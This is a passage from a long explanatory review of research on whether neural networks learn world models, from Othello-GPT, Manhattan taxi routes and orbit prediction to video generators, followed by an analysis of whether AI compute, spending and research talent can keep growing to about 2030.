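In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. Every move must flip at least one disc, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs elsewhere on the board, which keep changing.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game from the moves before it. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, so the input did not specify that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The team trained another version after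 removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, which rules out simple memorisation of games.

The team then trained a probe, a separate small network that uses Othello-GPT's internal activity to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25%, so it could not have computed the board by itself.

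A probe can still find information that the network never uses. Somebody could work out the time of day from the shadows in a photograph of a street, although nobody in the street is using the shadows to tell the time. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses its board, the team edited it. They picked a square and adjusted the network's activity, x, until the probe reported a different disc there:

x ← x − α × (slope of the probe's error, measured against the edited board)

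This works like ordinary training, with α as the step size, except that it changes the network's activity instead of its parameters. The team repeated the edit in the later layers, which would otherwise have restored part of the old board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

After the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions, counting both missed and illegal moves. Its predictions from before the edit would have averaged 2.68. The team also tried 1,000 edited boards that no legal game can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in Othello-GPT's training data, so it must calculate legal moves from its internal board. This is the best evidence that a network can form a working model of something it has never observed directly, just by learning to predict sequences.

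Later work found the same board representation in a simpler form and in other networks. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, had done badly when Li's team used them to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, showed that they do well at telling whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

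### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes the taxi network that 蒋 mentions, which gave sensible directions until there was a detour. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Some networks learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and one from random walks through the streets.

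The networks had learned the city by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted followed real streets, and a probe correctly identified which intersection they had reached more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking one turn at a time is too easy. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board, but more than 99% of the time its move is legal, because columns are rarely full. They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead:

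- **Do routes to the same place get the same continuations?** If two taxis reach an intersection by different streets and have the same destination, the same directions are open to both. The network fails if it accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other.
- **Do routes to different places get different continuations?** If a sequence of turns is possible from one intersection but not from another, the network should accept it only where it is possible.

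The team also imposed detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another real street. The destination always remained reachable.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is valid | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Same place, same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| Real differences between places recognised | 20% | 100% |
| Complete route is valid, no detours | 99% | 99% |
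| 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

The same-place test is strict because the team tried up to 30 continuations and counted a single disagreement as failure. The network trained on random walks scored 100% when the team checked only one turn ahead, so its errors appeared further along the route.

The team drew a map from 6,400 routes to see what city the networks' directions implied. Their software used real streets unless a route required an invented one. For the random-walk network, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. The team then added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. So the network's mistakes were not occasional slips by a system with a good map.

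The same tests complicate the Othello result. Li's team had trained a second Othello-GPT on about 110,000 championship games. When different openings led to the same board, this network treated them alike almost 0% of the time, compared with 98% for the network trained on random games. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each network's moves with other legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of games legally, while the other completed 97%. The championship network had far fewer games to learn from, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. But experts also play a narrow range of sensible moves, so their games show much less of what the rules allow.

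Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. Two sets of clues can leave exactly the same seating plans possible, so a model should accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but it passed this test in only 21% of cases. The best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, passed in 53% according to the paper's table, although Vafa and colleagues write in the text that no model exceeded 40%. All of these models came out before developers began training language models to reason at length.

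### From orbits to forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on two masses and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Kepler's ellipses describe the orbits of planets, while Newton's law of gravitation also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer could get from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

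They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. If it had already kept track of masses and distances, it should have learned this from a few examples, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong. When a program searched for formulas that fit these predictions, it found a different law for each of five groups of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and speeds recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible.

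The team ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. All three models can state Newton's law, so this may be another case of knowledge that a model has but doesn't apply.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly (R² of about 0.86), which made distances, and therefore forces, unreliable.

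Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead of bins. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors. The network then encoded the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, which is Kepler's model. It encoded force this precisely (0.999) only when the team limited it to the last two positions. There is a simple reason for this. Over a short time step Δt,

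next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Because the network is given only two positions, it has to calculate the acceleration, which in this simulation is the same as the force. The researchers had nearly built the answer into the design. They also relied on probes and did not edit the network's activity, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Othello.

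The result changes how to read the earlier failure, because a network that fits ellipses has a model of orbits. Over long stretches, it predicted more accurately than the network that calculated forces. But an ellipse can't predict the planet's path if a passing star pulls it off course. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model of the underlying mechanism will work in situations unlike the training data, but they did not test this.

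### Videos that look right

Video generators are a more ambitious case, because they have to show how a whole scene develops. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes them among the many kinds of system researchers now call world models. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, tested whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained the generators on simple animations of balls that rolled steadily, collided or flew through the air.

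Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training videos, the generators were accurate and improved with more data and larger networks. Outside that range their errors were roughly ten times larger, and neither more data nor larger networks helped much. The generators seemed to copy the most similar training example. When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, a ball of medium speed tended to become slow or fast. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator turned a blue ball into a blue square.

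The generators did better at combining familiar objects in new ways. When the team increased the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60, the share of physically wrong videos fell from 67% to 10%. A generator might therefore get the physics right in a video of a new kitchen full of familiar things but wrong in a video of an orbiting spacecraft.

These were small networks trained for the experiment. In 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues compared videos from larger generators, including OpenAI's Sora, with films of real physical experiments. They found no link between how realistic a video looked and how well it followed physics.

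Worlds that a user can explore also have to stay consistent when parts of them are out of view. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it said the model's worlds remain largely consistent for several minutes, with visual memory going back about one minute. A user who paints a wall, walks away and soon returns should find the paint still there. Genie 3 has no explicit three-dimensional map, so it learned this consistency from data. One minute is still very short for a household, where broken glass stays on the floor until somebody sweeps it up.

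### What the Richens theorem proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proves that under certain conditions an agent cannot be generally capable without a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested otherwise in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. The chance that an action has a given result never changes, and the agent always sees the whole situation. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

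Anyone who can watch what such an agent does when given different goals can then work out how its world behaves. Suppose a robot has a choice between two goals for ten glasses that it will drop: at most three of them break, or more than three break. By choosing the goal it is more likely to achieve, it reveals something about how often glasses break. If the observer keeps changing the number, the point at which the robot switches goals gives an estimate of the probability. The error of this estimate is at most

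√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

Real agents fail completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about competence. The team tested agents that fail this way in a small artificial world with 20 situations and five actions. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

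The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action, which need no world model. It also allows an agent's world model to miss rare events. If an event's probability is 0.01, the possible error at 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. This is a serious gap because common sense matters most when something odd happens, such as when a robot waiter finds a cockroach in a glass.

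Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also combine it with an earlier proof by Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent able to adapt to changed environments must have learned what causes what. Together, the results imply that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, but a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), concludes that general agents contain world models even without that assumption.

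The theorem implies that an agent like the one David Silver wants to build could not become general without acquiring a model of the world, even if nobody designed one. A network whose model is incoherent should also fail at long tasks, as the taxi networks did when routes included detours. The theorem doesn't show that large language models have world models, because nobody has shown that they are competent in the sense it requires.

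### Chess without a board

Gary Marcus argued in a June 2025 essay that generative AI fails to build robust models of the world. By this he means lasting records of what exists and what has happened, which a system updates as things change. His main example is chess. A language model trained on the rules and many games can state how each piece moves, but it may still make an illegal move during a game. He thinks this shows that the model imitates the language of chess without tracking the board.

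A shop that Anthropic let Claude run in its office that spring failed in a similar way. Claude sold goods for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

A transformer can learn to play chess. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained one with 50 million parameters only on written records of games. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe could recover the board position from its internal activity. A chatbot's illegal moves are therefore evidence about how it was trained rather than about what a neural network can learn.

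Defenders of language models also reply that newer ones reason for longer and can keep records outside the network. In a chess tournament Google's Kaggle held in August 2025, o3 beat Grok 4 four games to none in the final. Kimi K2, which did not reason at length, lost all four of its games to o3 because it could not produce legal moves. But the organisers gave every model the current position at each turn, so none of them had to remember the board.

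Anthropic later gave its shop newer models, a customer database and better records of stock and costs, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games also depended heavily on how much of its earlier work it could keep.

Marcus can answer that an outside record is what he had asked for. People also write things down, since a shopkeeper isn't expected to remember every sale. But a record helps only with what somebody thought to put in it. A stock list shows how many glasses are left, but a person carrying a glass also keeps track of the table edge, the wet floor and the child running past, without deciding to.

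### Concepts that a model uses but does not write

The Othello and taxi networks are tiny, and until recently researchers had run few experiments of this kind on the internals of a large commercial model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company published it in July 2026 with a short account for general readers, *A global workspace in language models*.

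For each word in the model's vocabulary, the team's method finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word, now or later, averaged over 1,000 varied texts. The researchers can then see which words' patterns are active while the model works on something else. When the model counted to five, the patterns for "halfway" and "done" became active, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Other active patterns showed that the model had detected a bug in a program and identified what a protein does from its raw sequence.

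When the team suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on more complex reasoning. As with the edited Othello board, this shows that the model uses the information in them. It is good evidence that a large language model forms its own description of a situation and does not only continue the text.

A representation of being halfway through a count describes only the present, whereas a world model in Craik's sense must also predict what follows from an event or an action. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction and class the original Othello work as a study of how a network represents the current state. Gurnee and colleagues call the method imperfect, and it works best for concepts that fit into a single token. Researchers might use it to find out whether a model that recommends walking to the car wash ever represents the car that would be left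 at home.

### Rewording, time and changed circumstances

In Othello, networks have come close to all three kinds of stability, but nobody has shown the same for everyday situations.

Two lists of moves that lead to the same board are like two wordings of one question, and the network trained on random games treated them alike 98% of the time. No taxi network treated equivalent inputs alike more than half the time, and neither did most of the language models on the seating puzzles. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Most of the models whose answers favored walking to the car wash gave that wrong answer for every wording of the question.

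Keeping a model of the world stable over time is harder. Li's team found that weaker probes identified a disc's colour most accurately when it had stayed the same for a while but not for too long, which suggests that Othello-GPT gradually loses old information. Liu's orbit network, when trained without noise, made small errors that grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the training largely fixed this. Written records help large language models most, but only with what someone wrote down.

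Networks cope with changed circumstances when their training has covered similar changes. Othello-GPT gave correct moves for impossible boards, and the random-walk taxi network still completed 97% of its routes when half its turns were replaced. The orbit and video networks did badly when a task or a speed was really new. DominoBench suggests that the leading models of late 2026 still have this problem, because a small change in a drawing often makes them predict the wrong outcome.

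Scale has helped unevenly. On the seating puzzles, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 recognised 57% of real differences between sets of clues, compared with 23% for the eight-billion version. The larger model scored 25% for treating equivalent clues alike, compared with 18% for the smaller one, a difference that could be chance. Liu's team found that more data helped a network learn which coordinates were neighbours, while widening the network beyond a certain point barely helped. In Kang's videos, scale reduced errors only inside the training range.

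The kind of data seems to matter more than the size of the network. In the taxi study, a network with 1.5 billion parameters scored 5% on the same-place test after training on 31 million near-shortest routes. A network of the same size scored 50% after training on random walks. The random walks provided almost three times as much data, but quantity is unlikely to be the main reason, because the smallest taxi network scored 10% with less than a tenth as much data as the near-shortest routes provided. Similarly, LeJEPA recovered the true position of a robot arm only when its training data covered all positions evenly.

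This is a problem for learning common sense from text, because people mostly write about the usual course of events, much as experts play sensible moves and taxis take short routes. More text of the same kind will contain few equivalents of the wrong turns that helped the random-walk network learn to navigate. Reinforcement learning can supply some, because a model that acts for itself makes mistakes and learns from the results.

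## Whether the growth of compute, talent and money can continue, and what it buys

The optimistic forecast depends on companies continuing to put more compute, talent and money into AI, and on those increases producing common sense. The first condition is easier to check, because there are records of chips, power stations and company finances.

### Training compute and the GPT-5 exception

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how many calculations go into training each major model. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations. GPT-4, released some 28 months earlier, used about 2 × 10^25, so the record rose 25-fold, or about fourfold a year. All these figures are estimates because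 companies rarely publish them, and somebody may have trained a larger model since.

The best models have not closely followed the trend towards more compute. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as for all later training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pretraining a model could fall from $200 million to $20 million, while later training would still cost $2 million.

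OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training tasks than it had. Competition also mattered. Epoch AI's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI saw it as a disaster that its big model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

Some people took this as proof that larger pretraining runs had stopped working, but they still improved models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow examined the trend across eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and which differed mainly in size. Extending that trend to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, roughly predicts GPT-4.5's actual performance. However, pretraining had become more expensive than other ways to improve a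 model.

OpenAI's spending on research compute grew despite the smaller final training run. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

### Who pays

Four companies pay for much of the new capacity. The table gives their planned capital spending for 2026, in billions of dollars, as collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The figures include some warehouses and offices, but most of the money goes to data centres and chips.

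| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–740 |

All four expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

Until this year, these companies could easily pay for their data centres out of their profits. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, finds that the four and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, while their businesses generated $542.9 billion. It was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. Meta's share price fell in October after results that looked strong at first glance. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*,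 attributes the fall to growing unease about spending on data centres.

Further growth therefore depends more on lenders and shareholders, and forecasters disagree about how long they will go along with it. 文 (2026), in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*, compares several forecasts:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI capital spending nearly doubles to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then levels off by early 2028 |
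| Goldman Sachs | The largest companies spend 50% more in 2027, or $1.2 trillion |
| Entext | Growth slows to about 25% in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley | Growth at cloud companies slows to 12% in 2028 |
| Capital Economics | AI investment falls by about 10% in 2028 |

The forecasts cover different groups of companies, so they are only roughly comparable. Investors have also become nervous. Shares in Dell, which sells AI servers, lost about half their value between 14 October and late November, according to CNA's *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test* (2026). JPMorgan's economists still expect only a "benign moderation" in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

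If spending leveled off, compute would still grow, because a company that spends the same sum each year keeps adding chips, and each generation of chips does more per dollar. But the growth would be far slower than fivefold.

### How long a yearly multiple can last

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a leading training run rises about 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar also rises about 1.49-fold a year, and multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gave an earlier, lower estimate of cost growth, 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

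Suppose the cost keeps rising 3.5-fold a year from about $500 million, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. If world output is about $120 trillion a year, 1% of it is $1.2 trillion. The time until a single training run costs that much is

ln(1,200 billion / 0.5 billion) / ln(3.5) = 7.78 / 1.25 ≈ 6.2 years

A run would cost 1% of world output in 2031. Choosing a different share changes the date surprisingly little, since a run would cost 0.1%, or $120 billion, in late 2029. At the lower growth rate of 2.4-fold, a run would not cost 1% until 2034.

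Nobody is likely to pay $1.2 trillion for one training run unless AI is already earning enormous sums. If budgets stopped rising and only chips improved, a hundredfold increase in compute would take nearly 12 years instead of just under three. This is the main reason forecasters such as Todd treat 2030 as a turning point.

The length of training runs also points to a slowdown at around the same time. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they will reach a year around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036. Developers are unlikely to want runs longer than that, because their methods would be outdated by the time the model was finished. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

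The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, that run's share of new chips doubles annually. If the largest run used 3% of one year's new chips, the largest run five years later would need nearly all of that year's, leaving almost none for users or other companies.

### Text, electricity and memory

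Money can't buy much more human writing. Epoch AI has put the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032, according to the Longterm Wiki. A rough calculation gives a similar date. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so a model trained with the Chinchilla recipe of 20 tokens per parameter needs

compute ≈ 0.3 × (number of tokens)²

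For 300 trillion tokens, that is 2.7 × 10^28 calculations, or 54 times as many as for Grok 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training run would reach that size in early 2028, about two and a half years after Grok 4. Developers can delay running out of text by repeating it, training on video or letting models generate their own data. But the taxi experiments suggested that common sense may need more examples of unusual events, not just more text.

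The main problem with electricity is how long construction takes. According to Epoch AI, power use is rising mainly because developers are using more chips, while the power per chip grows by only a few percent a year. JPMorgan expects companies to add 151 gigawatts of data centres between 2027 and 2031 for $7 trillion, or about $46 billion per gigawatt. One gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes, so 151 gigawatts is about as much as all the homes in the United States use.

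Because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, much of the money that companies raise in 2027 is for projects in 2028. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If the largest site grows only 2.5-fold in a little over a year, developers who want fivefold growth in training compute will have to train for longer or spread each run across several sites.

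Memory chips limit how many people can use a model. To generate text, a chip must hold the model's parameters in fast memory, along with a record of everything each user has given the model so far. The record grows with the length of the task, so an agent that works for hours uses much more memory than a short chat. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of an efficient open one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that a shortage is probably near for agents that work with long contexts.

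Scarcity also makes spending figures misleading. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Meta attributed one increase in its budget this year to "expectations for higher component pricing." To that extent, Meta is paying more for the same amount of compute.

### Researchers, human and artificial

Talent is harder to count than chips, partly because there is no agreed definition of an AI researcher. One rough measure is submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, which rose from about 9,500 in 2020 to about 21,600 in 2025, or 18% a year. Some researchers submit several papers and many people in companies submit none, so the number of researchers could have grown at a quite different rate. But it can't have grown nearly as fast as training compute, which at fivefold a year would have increased about 3,000-fold over the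 same period.

Human researchers' pay was one of the two largest costs of developing GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars for each model. If AI systems could do these researchers' work, the supply of researchers would depend mostly on the supply of chips.

AI companies say their models have begun to do AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully still needed human help.

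METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. AI mostly helps human researchers and cannot yet make very important contributions to model training without them.

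That is better evidence than the companies' own measures, because METR had access to internal data and had no model to sell. But its estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Faster progress on those doesn't show faster progress on noticing problems nobody thought to specify, such as a cockroach in a wine glass. AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so they can't fully make up for a shortage of chips.

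### Ord's argument that the newer methods pay off slowly

A developer with more compute can use it for a larger pretraining run, for more reinforcement learning, or to let the finished model reason for longer. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that all three give poor returns, and that the shift from pretraining to the other two has made the problem worse.

In OpenAI's 2020 scaling results, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, Ord notes in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). Halving the loss therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much. Ord finds the trend impressively regular but extremely inefficient. He grants that scaling may still be worth paying for, because a system able to do half of all human work would be worth far more than it cost to train.

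His October 2025 argument about reinforcement learning starts with two graphs OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students.

| What OpenAI increased 100-fold | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at the time of use | about 20% | about 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 33% | about 66% |

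At the slower rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. Results for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fit this pattern. Other researchers have estimated that 1,000 times more reasoning improves a model about as much as 100 times more training, which was roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. Ord concludes from these figures that a generation's worth of progress would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

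Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because it cost almost nothing compared with pretraining. If it makes up 1% of the training cost, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord expected companies to rely on longer reasoning after that, which they have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

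Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, but disputes how long the extra cost lasts, since the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed five million that December, at about a third of the cost. If prices fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

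Epoch AI also doubts Ord's factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, and Ord had only a few points to work with. In a study of smaller models, a better reinforcement learning method raised scores more than twice as much as a standard one for the same increase in compute.

These replies weaken the claim that the costs are permanent, but they are a weaker answer to the question of what the next advance will cost. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of any fixed level of performance has fallen quickly, but that much of the progress on advanced tests came from models that cost more to run. Part of that rise in cost is harmless. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now do larger tasks, which take more computation just as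 they would take a person more hours.

Longer reasoning may not reliably improve common sense. On the car-wash question, it helped some models much more than others. It can also be too slow, since a robot about to put a glass down on the edge of a table has no time to generate thousands of tokens.

### What the money has bought so far

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the method behind it. The expected score of a model on a test is

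score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on the test change with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α were 0.1, a model whose capability was 14 points above the difficulty would score about 80%.

The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Another Epoch AI estimate, which starts in April 2024, puts the rise at about 15 points a year. Progress therefore sped up just as developers moved money away from pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading of Ord's figures.

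METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so this measure can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

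Both measures favour tasks with clear answers. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a 50% success rate would be too low to be useful for a task such as carrying glasses. The index rests on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability, so gains in mathematics and programming can raise it quickly while common sense improves slowly.

### Scale or better methods

Researchers disagree widely about how much of this progress comes from better methods. The usual estimate, which Ord and Todd both take from Epoch AI, is that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year, which would be a gain of more than 6,000-fold over eight years. Byrnes credits better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, with less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Much of the difference arises because the usual estimate includes gains from better data, which Byrnes counts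 separately.

At the other extreme, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute a later developer needs to match an existing model may fall by a factor of 60 each year. Catching up is easier than getting there first because a developer can train a small model on a stronger one's answers. According to the post, the estimate leaves out many commercial models, whose compute is unknown, and a few models such as Grok 3 affect some of the results.

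Hans Gundlach and colleagues offered an explanation for part of this confusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that better methods made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. Even with other published improvements added, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from improvements whose benefit grows with scale, mainly the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer, whose advantage is modest in small models but becomes enormous as models grow.

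Scale and method therefore depend on each other, so their contributions can't be split into shares that add up to 100%. Without more compute, the transformer would have been a minor improvement, and the extra compute would have improved AI much less with older designs. If compute growth slows around 2030, progress in methods will probably slow too, because researchers will have fewer chips for experiments and less chance to use ideas that help only in very large models.

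### From continued growth to common sense

Whether growth lasts until about 2030 is a separate question from whether it brings common sense. Investors might lose patience in 2028, and a better training method could still produce common sense on existing chips. Or spending could rise every year until 2030 and produce models that are excellent at programming but still get simple questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to get a car washed.

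Compute is fairly likely to keep growing until at least 2028, because companies have already ordered the chips and begun the buildings. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Growth is less likely to continue at the full rate of fivefold a year until 2030, given the banks' forecasts and the limits on chips and text. Four more years at that rate would increase training compute 625-fold. According to the scaling law for text prediction, that would close about 60% of the remaining gap to an ideal predictor, assuming there was enough text.

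The evidence linking this to common sense is mostly correlational. Over the two years in which the capabilities index rose fastest, the best score on SimpleBench nearly doubled. But during that time developers changed their training methods, data and tools as well as their budgets. Comparisons of models that differ mainly in size give weaker results. On the seating puzzles, for example, the larger Llama-3 was hardly better than the smaller one at treating equivalent clues alike.

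Common sense may also lag because more of the new money goes to reinforcement learning, and everyday situations offer few checkable answers to train on. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its office. None met the standard it sets for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index.

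## Whether a non-mainstream design could reach general intelligence first

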